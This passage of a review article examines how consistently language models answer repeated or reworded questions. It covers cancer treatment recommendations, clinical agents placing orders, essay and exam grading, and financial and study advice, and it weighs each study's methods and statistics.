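The match rates are also less impressive than they look, because the board chose chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases. A rule that always recommended chemotherapy would match the board 72% of the time and be perfectly repeatable. The models did worse on surgery, which was the other common decision and had the most serious consequences. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and unnecessary treatments, they got 0.40 to 0.52 for surgery and 0.62 to 0.84 for chemotherapy. The researchers also found that the models' explanations read fluently whether or not the recommendation matched the board, so a doctor can't tell which of two contradictory answers is better by how persuasive the explanations are.

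### Do models vary less than doctors?

Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, gave seven models a 2017 survey that 137 primary care physicians had answered, and concluded that the models were more consistent than the physicians. The physicians read about two patients with several health risks each and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to discuss each of a dozen or so services, such as cancer screening or help with quitting smoking. They did this for a long visit and for a short one with five minutes to spare.

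Consistency was measured as the standard deviation of the ratings. For the long visits, the median standard deviation was about 0.4 points for the models and 0.8 for the physicians. For the short visits, it was about 0.5 for the models and 1.4 for the physicians.

Neither figure measures repeatability. The physicians' figure shows how much 137 different people disagreed, since each took the survey once. For the models, the researchers wrote 137 descriptions of doctors, varying in age, sex, experience and type of practice, and told the models to answer as each one. The models' figure therefore combines random variation between runs with the effect of changing the description. The study found that one model playing 137 doctors produces a narrower range of opinions than 137 real doctors do. To compare repeatability, the researchers would have had to give the same physician the same survey twice.

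Random variation between runs is only one part of the models' figure, so a typical model's ratings probably moved by no more than about half a point from run to run. A change that small can still move a service from 3 (neutral) to 4 (the doctor is likely to discuss it).

A narrow range of opinions can also be a drawback. For the first patient's short visit, 62 of the 137 physicians rated advice about diet at 4 or 5, but three of the models didn't do so for any of the 137 descriptions. A patient who saw several of the physicians would probably have heard about diet from at least one, while a patient who consulted one of those three models would almost never have heard about it.

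In a second experiment in the same paper, each model revised the physicians' average ratings in 30 independent sessions for every combination of scenario and prompt. The researchers used those sessions to estimate how many years of life the revised priorities would gain, but their consistency analysis covers only the 137 descriptions.

### Agents that place orders

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether agents connected to a hospital's record system place the same orders when given identical inputs. These agents can order tests or prescribe drugs themselves, whereas a model that only gives advice leaves the doctor a chance to notice a contradiction.

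Researchers tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 clinical tasks in a simulated record system. Five of its ten families of tasks can require an order or a new entry, such as recording a blood pressure, referring a patient to a surgeon, or replacing potassium if the last blood test was low. The researchers took the first ten tasks from each of these five families and ran each task five times per model at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs.

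MedAgentBench normally scores one attempt per task as a pass or a fail. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead compared the orders issued across five runs of each task. Two runs counted as different if one left out an order that the other issued, sent it to a different address in the record system, or changed its clinical content, such as the drug, dose or recorded value. They excluded tasks in which none of the five runs issued an order, because those tasks can't show a difference in orders.

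| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.05 | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Set of orders differed | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing from some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders sent to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
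| Pairwise disagreement between sets of orders | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

*Number of tasks out of 50, over five runs, except in the last row. One task can show several kinds of difference.*

At a temperature of 0.7, Llama's orders differed across runs in all 43 tasks in which it ordered anything. Pairwise disagreement was 0.78, so two runs would usually have been enough to show a difference. Disagreement had been 0.05 at the lower temperature, and it rose partly because Llama began placing orders in many tasks where it had previously placed none. But of the 20 tasks in which it ordered at both temperatures, ten changed from consistent to inconsistent orders and none changed the other way.

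Some of the differences were technical. A referral sent to one address in the record system creates an order, but the same referral sent to a more general address doesn't. When the researchers sent an identical referral to both, the server accepted the first and rejected the second with an error. During the benchmark, however, MedAgentBench checks only that the request is readable and never passes it to the server, so the agent gets a success message either way and can't find out that it used the wrong address.

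Missing orders were also easy to overlook. In the 26 tasks where Llama placed an order in some runs but not in others, 72 runs had no order, and in 61 of these the agent simply declared that it had finished. Some of those runs may have been right, because ordering nothing can be correct in three of the families. But the correct action is the same in all five runs of a task, so at least one run of each of these 26 tasks must have been wrong.

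The differences in clinical content are the most worrying. In one task, Llama had to record a blood pressure of 118 over 77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for the upper number, and two others used the code for the lower number, one entering 118 and the other 77. A lower number of 118 would wrongly suggest dangerously high blood pressure. In a task about low magnesium, one run ordered a gram of magnesium, while another only added an entry to the record.

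The benchmark's score did not capture much of this. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the orders changed between runs but the verdict was "fail" all five times. The score was consistent, but someone trying to repair the agent would need to know that it omitted the referral in one run and misaddressed it in another.

These rates don't carry over to the strongest models. Both models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers compressed their weights to four bits so that they would run on a single consumer GPU. The models passed 18 to 31% of runs, and no agent passed all five runs of a task while changing what it ordered. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, but it can't show whether capable agents vary their orders across successful runs. The tested version of the benchmark also requires agents to write raw web requests, which caused many of the errors.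 A later version provides ready-made tools instead, and GPT-4.1 completed 91% of its tasks.

The sample is also effectively small, because tasks within a family are very similar. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated each family as one unit, the uncertainty range for two of the four combinations of model and temperature ran from 0 to 100%. Compression also affected the kind of failure. When Qwen ran at eight bits instead of four, the number of tasks with misaddressed orders fell from eight to none, but the number with missing orders rose from four to twelve. The researchers acknowledge that a frontier model might show none of these problems.

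*PhysicianBench* (2026) tests frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks in a health record system, with three runs per task. It measures consistency by estimating the chance that three runs all succeed. If *c* of the three runs succeeded, the estimate is (*c*/3)³, so a task with one failure still gets 0.30. A task that fails three times gets zero whether the agent made the same mistake three times or three different mistakes. This measure suits a hospital that wants to know how often an agent completes its work, but it can't detect the changes in orders that Bellibatlu and colleagues found. The closest evidence for stronger models comes from Khatchadourian's financial agents, whose steps varied more than their decisions.

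### Questions with and without a settled answer

Models repeat themselves far more when the question has only one reasonable answer. Before running their agents, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent three clinical prompts to the same two models 20 times each, using the same settings for all three. With sampling on, a prompt asking for a laboratory value from a patient's note produced one distinct text from one model and three from the other. Two open-ended prompts, about a treatment choice and the most urgent action for a patient whose condition was worsening, produced 14 to 20 distinct texts out of 20. These counts measure differences in wording, so distinct texts may still give the same advice.

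Models are also fairly consistent when they extract and classify information from real records. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* had a model flag the cost-related points that a surgeon should discuss with knee-replacement patients. Across three runs, 95 to 97% of the model's 408 decisions matched between runs.

The format of a question can affect how consistently models answer it, even when experts agree on the answer. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, four recent models, including ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, answered questions about the blood disorder thalassemia in separate sessions. Their answers were consistent 93 to 95% of the time on single-choice questions, but only 72 to 84% of the time on multiple-choice questions. When several options can be correct, a model has to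 decide on each one separately, so it has more chances to change its answer.

Cancer care includes both kinds of question. In 17 cases in the Korean study, none of the four models' first answers matched the tumor board's. All 17 were among the 76 patients for whom surgery was at least conceivable. The position of the other 31 patients' tumors ruled out surgery, one of the main options. This measures the models' agreement with the board, not their consistency with themselves, but it shows where the choice was hardest.

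*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies covering 3,845 patients. Models usually matched the specialists on common cancers with detailed guidelines but did worse on rare cancers and borderline cases. One study found 93% agreement for prostate cancer. In a brain tumor study, GPT-4 matched the experts on clear-cut cases but tended to recommend too much treatment in uncertain ones. The reviewers warn that the studies used different models, prompts and scoring, so comparing them can't prove that harder cases caused the worse results.

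Across 11 breast cancer studies, models agreed with the experts in 16% to 94% of cases. Konzmann and colleagues attribute this range mainly to newer models, better prompts and differences in study quality. Random variation between runs probably explains only a small part of the range, because it tends to average out over many patients. In the Korean study, the share of cases matching the board had a standard deviation of 3 to 8 points across the four rounds, far too little to explain a 78-point gap.

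Only nine of the 31 reviewed studies asked the same question more than once, so most couldn't have detected run-to-run variation. Only three fully reported settings such as temperature, and only four separated minor disagreements from clinically serious ones. In the rest, a small difference in dose could count the same as recommending the wrong treatment.

The repeated-query results that Konzmann and colleagues single out also vary widely. ChatGPT gave fully consistent answers for only 32% of cases in a study of 362 breast cancer patients, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 100% consistent in a study of head and neck cancer. The two studies covered different diseases, so these figures don't show how much the models differ in reliability. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5 had pairwise agreement of only 74% on the Korean cases.

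Giving a model treatment guidelines does not remove the variation in its recommendations when the guidelines leave a choice. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Thinking German, European and American guidelines to consult and no access to the web. They asked it what treatment 30 patients should receive after cancer surgery under each set of guidelines, in three runs on different days. The recommendation differed between runs in 29 of the 90 combinations of patient and guideline, a flip rate of 32%.

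Agreement was highest for pancreatic cancer, where the guidelines recommend chemotherapy after surgery for most patients whose cancer hasn't spread. It was lower for colorectal cancer, where the right treatment depends on several risk factors and the guidelines sometimes allow either chemotherapy or monitoring, so two runs with different recommendations may both follow the guidelines. The hospital's tumor board departed from the German guidelines in 30% of cases, the same rate as the model's most common answer.

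*Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots were only slightly less consistent on questions where experts had failed to agree. It asked five chatbots nine questions about bone stress injuries, three times each. Experts had fully agreed on the answers to three of the questions, partly agreed on three and failed to agree on three. Two reviewers scored the consistency of each set of answers from 1 to 3. The average was 2.03 for the questions without expert agreement and 2.30 for each of the other two groups. The chatbots differed more from one another, with averages ranging from 1.89 for Microsoft Copilot to 2.56 for ChatGPT.

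Three questions per group is too few for a firm conclusion, and the scores are hard to interpret because reviewers marked down changes in emphasis as well as changes in advice. The number of acceptable answers may matter more than the difficulty of the case, since scores in the study by Shyr and colleagues varied less for rare-disease patients than for exam questions. A rare disease can be hard to identify but have only one correct diagnosis, while a routine question, such as when to restart apixaban, can have two defensible answers.

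## Repeated grading and study advice in education

Grading should be more repeatable than medical advice, because a rubric (the list of what earns marks) leaves a grader less room to choose. Repeated runs of one model usually produce similar marks. But the marks depend heavily on which model does the grading, and a small difference between runs can decide whether a student passes.

### Twelve models and 2,377 essays

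The most thorough test is *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit by Sunkavalli, an independent researcher who pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any scores. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from a 2012 competition in automated grading. Each model scored each of its essays three times at a temperature of 0.7.

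ENEM essay scores run from 0 to 1,000, and Sunkavalli split the variance in these scores by source. Random variation between runs accounted for 7.8% of the variance, a standard deviation of about 43 points, or roughly one step on one of the five skills that make up the score. If a different model from the panel graded the essay each time, the standard deviation would be about 98 points.

Sunkavalli also calculated how reliable a single run is, using the same formula as the intraclass correlation. Nine models reached at least 0.80 with one run, and the other three did when two runs were averaged. At temperature zero, the six cheapest models scored between 0.90 and 1.00 with one run. The models had to answer in at most 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before giving a score. Graders that reason first may behave differently.

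### Repeatable but severe

The models disagreed far more about how harshly to grade. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a gap of 219 points. Automated graders are usually checked by their correlation with human scores, which would miss this gap because a correlation doesn't change if a grader takes 100 points off every essay. All twelve models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

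The human ENEM scores came from practice websites that don't identify who graded each essay, so the comparison with human graders is weak, but the gap between the two models doesn't depend on it. Each English essay had scores from two trained raters, whose averages differed by at most 1% of the score range. The averages of the harshest and most lenient of the eleven models differed by 15 to 33%. Comparing these extremes with two people exaggerates the contrast, but on a like-for-like measure, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

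Newer models can also grade harshly. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), 36% of human ratings of English learners' essays were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the ratings from each of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Averaging more runs doesn't correct this. Averaged over three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores still had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 243 points against the human scores. Judging by the panel's average run-to-run variance, an unlimited number of runs would lower the error only to about 242. Sunkavalli concludes that repetition makes a score stable without making it more accurate. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best model's scores were further from the human scores than the two trained raters' scores were from each other.

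If the pass mark for ENEM essays were 600, Amazon's Nova Lite would fail 56% of all essays despite passing human scores. Sunkavalli then corrected the model's scores by its average error on 100 human-scored essays. This reduced wrongful fails to 10% of all essays, but 16% now passed when they should have failed. A single correction can't suit every student because the models' severity sometimes depends on the quality of the essay. On two of the English sets, the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, and on another they were harsher on weak ones.

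Upgrading to a newer version of a model also changed the scores.

| Upgrade | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest change, from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, is a drop of 133 points, or 13% of the scale. A school that switched between them mid-year would see its average fall by that much even if its students wrote as well as before. The direction of the change isn't predictable either, since Sonnet became more lenient with one upgrade and much harsher with the next.

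A school may not be able to choose when it upgrades its model. Partway through the audit, the platform stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4 to Sunkavalli's account, so only eleven models graded the English essays. A school can check for a shift by having both versions grade the same essays. Sunkavalli estimates that 20 essays would reveal any of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100.

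### Handwritten exams

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to grade 60 papers from a real computer graphics midterm at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. The exam was worth 20 marks, and students wrote their answers by hand in a mix of Arabic and English. From a single instruction, the agent read the marking scheme, divided nearly all of the papers among ten copies of itself and wrote a grade report for each student.

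A week later, a new session graded 15 of the papers again with the same files and settings. The two marks for a paper differed by 0.78 on average and by 2 at most, and the intraclass correlation was 0.96. Multiple-choice answers got the same mark both times in 96% of cases. The shape-drawing question got the same mark on only 5 of the 15 papers, and its intraclass correlation was 0.52.

None of the 15 papers crossed a grade boundary (10, 14 or 17 marks) between the two sessions, but with so few papers the true crossing rate could still be as high as 18%. If marks follow a bell curve with the average and spread of these papers, differences of this size between sessions should push two or three of the 15 across a boundary, so the result was probably lucky.

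AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, had graded these papers by hand. The agent was more generous, with first marks 1.18 higher than the teacher's on average. The average gap between agent and teacher was 1.45 marks, nearly twice the gap between the agent's two sessions. On other papers, the agent sometimes gave credit for keywords when the answer showed no understanding, or read a crossed-out answer as the student's final choice. The agent flagged 46 of the 60 papers for the teacher to review, mainly because it had to flag any paper within two marks of a boundary. This leaves the teacher with much of the work.

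Marks varied less between runs on a larger exam. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to grade a mathematics entrance exam for engineering students in Belgium. The model judged from an image of each answer whether it met each criterion on a list, and ordinary software added up the points. When the model graded 435 geometry scripts four times, two runs differed by an average of 0.58 points out of 40, or 1.4% of the scale, compared with AlGhamdi's 3.9% (0.78 out of 20).

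The yes-or-no criteria may explain part of the difference, since the model doesn't have to decide on partial credit, but the exams and the models also differed. Even so, only 94.7% of the geometry scripts got the same pass or fail result all four times, so about 23 students passed in some runs and failed in others.

Human examiners are also inconsistent. Schaus and Ronval cite research going back to 1913 in which different examiners gave the same script very different marks, and note that a single examiner's marks shift with fatigue and the quality of the previous script. None of the studies described here had a teacher grade the same work twice, so they can't show whether a model's grades are more repeatable than a teacher's.

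### Scoring one criterion at a time

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, tested the scoring behind a tool that gives writers feedback. GPT-4.1 scored 640 short essays by learners of English five times each at temperature zero. It rated content, organization, vocabulary and language use separately, and the tool combined the ratings into a total out of 100. The total's standard deviation across the five runs averaged 1.69 points. Agreement between runs was 0.95 by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but counts near misses as partial agreement. Agreement with expert graders on a similar scale was only 0.68, even after averaging the five runs.

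Each rating is a whole number, so it either stays the same or changes by at least one level. An average of 1.69 points can therefore combine totals that don't change with others that change by several points. In the five-level example that Bai and colleagues give, moving up one level on a criterion worth 25% of the total adds 5 points. The average standard deviation for content was 0.11 levels, as it would be if about a quarter of the essays had a content rating one level off in one of the five runs and the rest never changed.

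Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored short answers more consistently at a lower temperature. Xue, Xiao and colleagues had it score the answers repeatedly and got a kappa of 0.985 at temperature zero and 0.750 at temperature 1, according to AlGhamdi's review. Teachers can't always set the temperature, so results at higher temperatures may be closer to what they would get. The review also reports that an older model, ChatGPT 3.5, changed the letter grade in 40 to 45% of repeated gradings.

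Rao and Callison-Burch found that a model's probabilities can show which grading verdicts are likely to change. They tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev gave 819 verdicts on whether 121 students' answers to chemistry questions met each criterion, and the researchers repeated the whole test five times in one day. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once (2.9% or 3.3%, depending on how the researchers posed the question). Every verdict that changed had an average probability between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% threshold for meeting a criterion.

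A school could therefore send the verdicts in that range to a teacher and accept the rest. In this test, that would have caught every verdict that changed but missed most of the errors, because Jev disagreed with the teaching assistants' marks on 19% of the verdicts.

Jev is closer to a classifier than to a chatbot, so its 3% figure may not apply to models that write text. In a small check, the same researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna repeat 82 verdicts on essays, dialogues and other texts, and 11 changed. Most of the criteria had several levels instead of two, which gives a verdict more ways to change. Luna also returned only a verdict and an explanation, without a probability that would show which verdicts were close calls.

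### A student near the pass mark

Suppose an exam is worth 20 marks, the pass mark is 10, and a model's marks for the same paper have a standard deviation of 1. This is somewhat more variation than in the studies above, where the standard deviation was about 0.7 marks for AlGhamdi's agent and averaged about 0.9 for the audited essay graders after their scores are converted to a 20-mark scale. If the marks follow a bell curve, the chance of failing depends on the average mark the model would give the paper over many runs.

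| Model's average mark for the paper | Chance of failing, one run | Chance that two runs disagree on pass or fail | Chance of failing, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10.5 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| 11.0 | 16% | 27% | 1% |
| 12.0 | 2% | 4% | under 0.1% |

A paper that deserves 10.5 by the model's own standard gets a failing grade almost a third of the time. Averaging the grades from five runs cuts this to 13%.

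The benefit of averaging depends on the model grading to the right standard. Suppose the teacher would give the paper 10.5, but the model is one mark harsher and gives it 9.5 on average. The student then fails 69% of the time with one run and 87% of the time with the average of five. Averaging makes the wrong result more likely in this case, so a school needs to compare the model's severity with that of its own teachers before paying for more runs.

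### Which course, which college

Students also ask models what to study and where to apply, but researchers have hardly ever asked a model the same question of this kind several times. The closest study is *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* by Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026). They told six models to act as experienced school counselors and answer multiple-choice questions about imaginary students, such as whether a student should go straight to work or attend a good university, with other options in between. In the main experiment, they asked each question once and collected 243,000 answers to see whether advice changed with the student's background.

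To justify running the experiment once, the researchers ran part of it five times with one model, DeepSeek Chat v3.2. The intraclass correlation was 0.89, so about 11% of the variation in the answers came from differences between runs.

That figure is a poor guide to how often a student would get different advice. It covers all ten of the study's topics, including how severely to discipline a student and how urgently to deal with absences, and mixing such different questions raises the intraclass correlation. The repeated prompts also contained almost no information. One read, in full, that a student "is being evaluated for college recommendations". The model had to reply with a single letter, while a real student would get several paragraphs and a list of colleges. In the financial experiments, free-text advice varied more between runs than single numbers did, and college advice may well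 do the same.

*Where Should I Study?* (2025) collected university recommendations from three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B named 481 different universities in 13,176 responses, Mistral 7B named 229 in 10,994 and Gemma 7B named 96 in 6,900. The prompts varied the student's gender, economic class and nationality, so these counts don't measure how much the recommendations would change if the same student asked twice.

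A study of voting advice has a better design. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a model recommend a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents twice. The model named the same party both times for 85% of them. About 900 people received different advice, but each party's total number of recommendations was almost identical in the two rounds. A college advice study that reported only how often a model recommended each university could miss similar changes in the advice to individual students.

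A study that asked a model about each of 500 students twice could measure a disagreement rate of 15% to within about 3 percentage points. To find out which students get unstable advice, it would also have to ask about some of them many more times, ideally the 59 times needed to show that a model deviates less than 5% of the time.

The prompts should come from real students in their own words. Some should include the student's grades, budget and interests and others should leave them out, because missing information probably adds to the variation. The researchers should use the models and settings that students use, and repeat part of the test on later dates to detect changes between model versions.

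The researchers would also have to decide what counts as different advice. Two lists of colleges can overlap only partly and still suit the student equally well, so they should score the field of study, the type of institution and the named colleges separately. They should also check facts such as entry requirements and application deadlines separately, because these have only one right answer. For comparison, they could give the same student's file to human counselors twice, some weeks apart.

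## Experiments that change the wording or the person asking

A researcher who wants to know whether a model advises women differently from men can send it the same question twice, changing only the asker's sex. The answers may differ because of that change or by chance, so the researcher also has to send each version several times and measure how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Researchers can test consistency across wordings in the same way, by rephrasing the question instead of changing the asker.

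### Telling an effect from chance

Suppose a model recommends restarting apixaban for the woman with the bleeding ulcer in 60% of runs. A tester changes "woman" to "man" and asks once about each patient. Even if the patient's sex has no influence on the model, the two answers will conflict 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and the tester could mistake the difference for bias.

Counting conflicting answers is a poor test for bias, even with many runs. Suppose the model recommends restarting in 60% of runs about the woman and only 40% of runs about the man, a serious difference. Two answers about the same patient would then conflict 48% of the time, and an answer about the woman would conflict with an answer about the man 52% of the time. If the two probabilities are *p* and *q*, the extra disagreement is (*p* − *q*)², which is small unless the gap is large. Comparing the two shares directly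 works better, because random variation can change the gap in either direction, while a bias shifts it consistently in one. Even so, detecting a gap between 60% and 40% four times out of five takes about 97 runs of each version.

Researchers can also use many cases instead of repeating each one. If they ask about 1,000 different patients, once as a woman and once as a man, a consistent difference will show up in the totals. Adamczyk and colleagues used this method in their main experiment on school advice. A study with only a few cases and one answer to each can't use either method.

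### Seven chatbots and three households

Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026), of the University of Georgia and the University of Rome Tor Vergata, asked seven chatbots about three households and then changed the race or gender of the person described. According to the University of Georgia's own account (Peat, 2026), the first question comes from a 30-year-old earning $100,000, with an unemployed spouse, two children and no mortgage, who asks how much to keep in emergency savings. In the second, a retired couple asks how much of their retirement fund to withdraw each year. The third comes from a 30-year-old in the same position as the first, who has $300,000 to invest and wants to take little risk. The researchers used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, and according to Quartz (2026), they sent all the prompts within one week of August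 2025.

In *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think*, White reports that seven chatbots gave very different answers to the same prompt. Their suggested emergency funds ranged from $19,500 to $37,500. The chatbots may have all followed the familiar advice to save three to six months of expenses but picked different ends of that range, since $19,500 is three months at $6,500 and $37,500 is six months at $6,250. On the investment question, Gemini told the client to consult a professional, and the other six recommended between 15% and 40% in stocks.

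Some of the advice also changed with the client's race and gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for white men, while Claude recommended $37,500 every time. DeepSeek put 75% of the African American man's portfolio in bonds, compared with 30% for the white man and the white woman. Meta AI, by contrast, gave the African American man the most stocks and the white woman the most bonds.

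Whether this is bias depends on how much each chatbot's answers vary when the client stays the same. The researchers' conference abstract describes sending the same prompts to every chatbot and then changing the race or gender. It mentions no repeated runs, and neither do Peat, Quartz or White. If the researchers asked each question once, they have no estimate of chance variation to compare with the differences.

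Chance could account for several of these differences. Six chatbots answered all three questions with figures and Gemini answered two, which makes 20 combinations of chatbot and question. Each combination allows two comparisons, the white woman with the white man and the African American man with the white man, so there are 40 in total. If a chatbot changed its figure on 15% of repeats, about six of the 40 would differ even if race and gender had no effect.

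DeepSeek's 45-point gap in bonds is harder to attribute to chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues repeated savers' prompts, GPT-5.2's stock share had a median standard deviation of 6.5 points, so two runs would typically differ by much less than 45. But nobody has published DeepSeek's variation on this question, and the gap was picked out after the fact as one of the most striking of 40 results. The emergency fund results suggest a real effect because three chatbots moved in the same direction, but three random changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

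The published accounts conflict on retirement withdrawals. Peat writes that all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% a year to everyone. White reports that five recommended 4% and two recommended 5%. Quartz reports that two recommended 5% for some demographic profiles and 4% for others. White and Quartz can both be right if White counted a chatbot under 5% whenever it gave that figure to anyone. Peat's version fits neither, so it is probably a simplification. The difference matters to the study's conclusion because, if Quartz is right, even the most uniform of the three answers varied with the client. A retiree with $500,000 would be told to withdraw $25,000 or $20,000 a year, and without repeated runs it's impossible to know whether the client's race or gender determined the amount.

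### A thousand investors, five times each

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) repeated its prompts, which the Georgia study does not seem to have done. The researchers invented 1,000 investors who differed in nine ways, including risk tolerance, goal, income, age, gender and ethnicity, with the last two signaled by name. They asked GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to choose one of three portfolios for each investor, with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. They asked each model about each investor five times, at the model's default settings.

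| Model | Same portfolio in all five runs | Fleiss' kappa | Share of answers choosing the safest portfolio | Gender effect | Ethnicity effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 0.93 | 47.1% | None detected | Safer portfolios for non-white clients |
| GPT 5.5 | 89.2% | 0.92 | 48.7% | None detected | None detected |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 0.87 | 27.8% | Riskier portfolios for women | None detected |

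No model recommended the safest portfolio to an investor in one run and the riskiest to the same investor in another. But with only three portfolios to choose from, any change moved the stock share by at least 30 percentage points.

Repeated runs help separate real differences between models from noise. On average, two runs of Gemini agreed on 95.8% of investors. Gemini's most common choice matched GPT 5.5's for 94.2% of investors, so the two models differed about as little as Gemini's runs did from one another. Claude's most common choice matched GPT 5.5's for only 74.4%. Claude chose a riskier portfolio than GPT 5.5 for 253 investors and a safer one for three, a split too lopsided to be due to chance.

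The gender and ethnicity effects were much smaller. Claude's odds of choosing a riskier portfolio (the probability of choosing one divided by the probability of not choosing one) were 1.44 times as high for women as for otherwise identical men. Gemini's odds were 0.63 to 0.69 times as high for Black, Hispanic and Asian clients as for white clients.

As an example, the researchers calculated results for a single 45-year-old white man with a moderate risk tolerance, an income of $300,000 and 30 years until retirement. Gemini would choose the riskiest portfolio for him 37% of the time, and 27% to 29% of the time if he weren't white. Claude would choose it for him 17% of the time and, based on its odds ratio, about 23% of the time for a woman. The researchers picked this client because he is close to the boundary between two portfolios, where small effects look largest.

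The evidence for these two effects is weaker than reported. The test for each model treats its 5,000 answers as independent, although they concern only 1,000 investors. Repeating a prompt is the right way to measure chance variation, but it adds little information about gender, because the investor has the same name in all five runs. In the worst case, the 5,000 answers carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the margins of error should be √5, or about 2.2, times as wide. Claude's gender effect, reported as 3.9 standard errors from zero, would then be about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Gemini's ethnicity effect would be even weaker.

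An earlier version of *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, posted on May 14, 2026, found no significant influence of gender or ethnicity in any model. By then the researchers had done only the first run, on May 8. They did the other four on May 28. This adds to the doubt, because the extra runs may have revealed small real effects or made weak ones look more certain than they were. In one more run at temperature zero, Gemini again leaned toward safer portfolios for non-white clients, but 1,000 answers were too few to confirm the pattern.

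Neither effect would necessarily carry over to an ordinary conversation. Each profile stated the client's risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income, so a model had little left to infer from a name. The researchers acknowledge that gender and ethnicity may matter more when a client leaves those facts out, as most savers did in the experiment by Choukhmane and colleagues.

### The same question in other words

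*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested the effects of wording and chance separately on the same exam questions. Nine open models, now old, answered under ten wordings of each question, then under a single wording with five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly named William McKinley as the man on the $500 bill under one wording but chose Benjamin Franklin under another.

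On competition mathematics, the highest pairwise agreement any model reached was 69.8% across wordings and 74.6% across seeds. The two figures may come from different models, but this rough comparison suggests that changing the seed can affect answers almost as much as rewording the question. Much of this inconsistency does not show up in accuracy, which varied by only 0.8 to 3.4 points across seeds.

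Nalbandyan and colleagues also rearranged the options in the multiple-choice questions. On the harder of the two exams, accuracy changed by 4 to 13.5 points depending on the model. The investor experiment always listed its three portfolios in the same order, so the high agreement between its runs doesn't show that the models would choose the same portfolios from a reshuffled list.

A model can give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, yet change most of that answer when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table comparing gene activity in lung tumors and lymph nodes, with the size of each gene's difference and a p-value measuring the strength of the evidence for it. The models had to choose from 127 borderline genes the 20 most likely to show a real difference. Riasat requested a temperature of zero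 and ran each prompt ten times, and each model returned virtually the same list every time.

Riasat then compared the lists produced by two versions of the prompt. Claude listed the same 20 genes under both. ChatGPT's two lists shared 17 of 20 genes (Jaccard index 0.74), and Gemini's shared only three (0.08). Ten identical answers to the first prompt would not have shown a Gemini user that the second would replace almost the entire list.

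However, the two prompts asked for different things, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemini is erratic. The first told the models to use both the size of the difference and the strength of the evidence. The second told them to rank primarily by size and to use the p-value only for ties and near-ties. Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent but acknowledges that the change in emphasis may have shifted the criteria.

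Gemini may simply have followed its instructions. When Riasat gave it a prompt almost identical to the first, it listed exactly the 20 genes with the strongest evidence. A list ranked by size could easily share only three genes with that one. ChatGPT's list for the same prompt shared five genes with the strongest-evidence ranking, so it may already have favored size, leaving less to change. Sorting the table by size would give the correct answer to the second prompt and show which model followed it.

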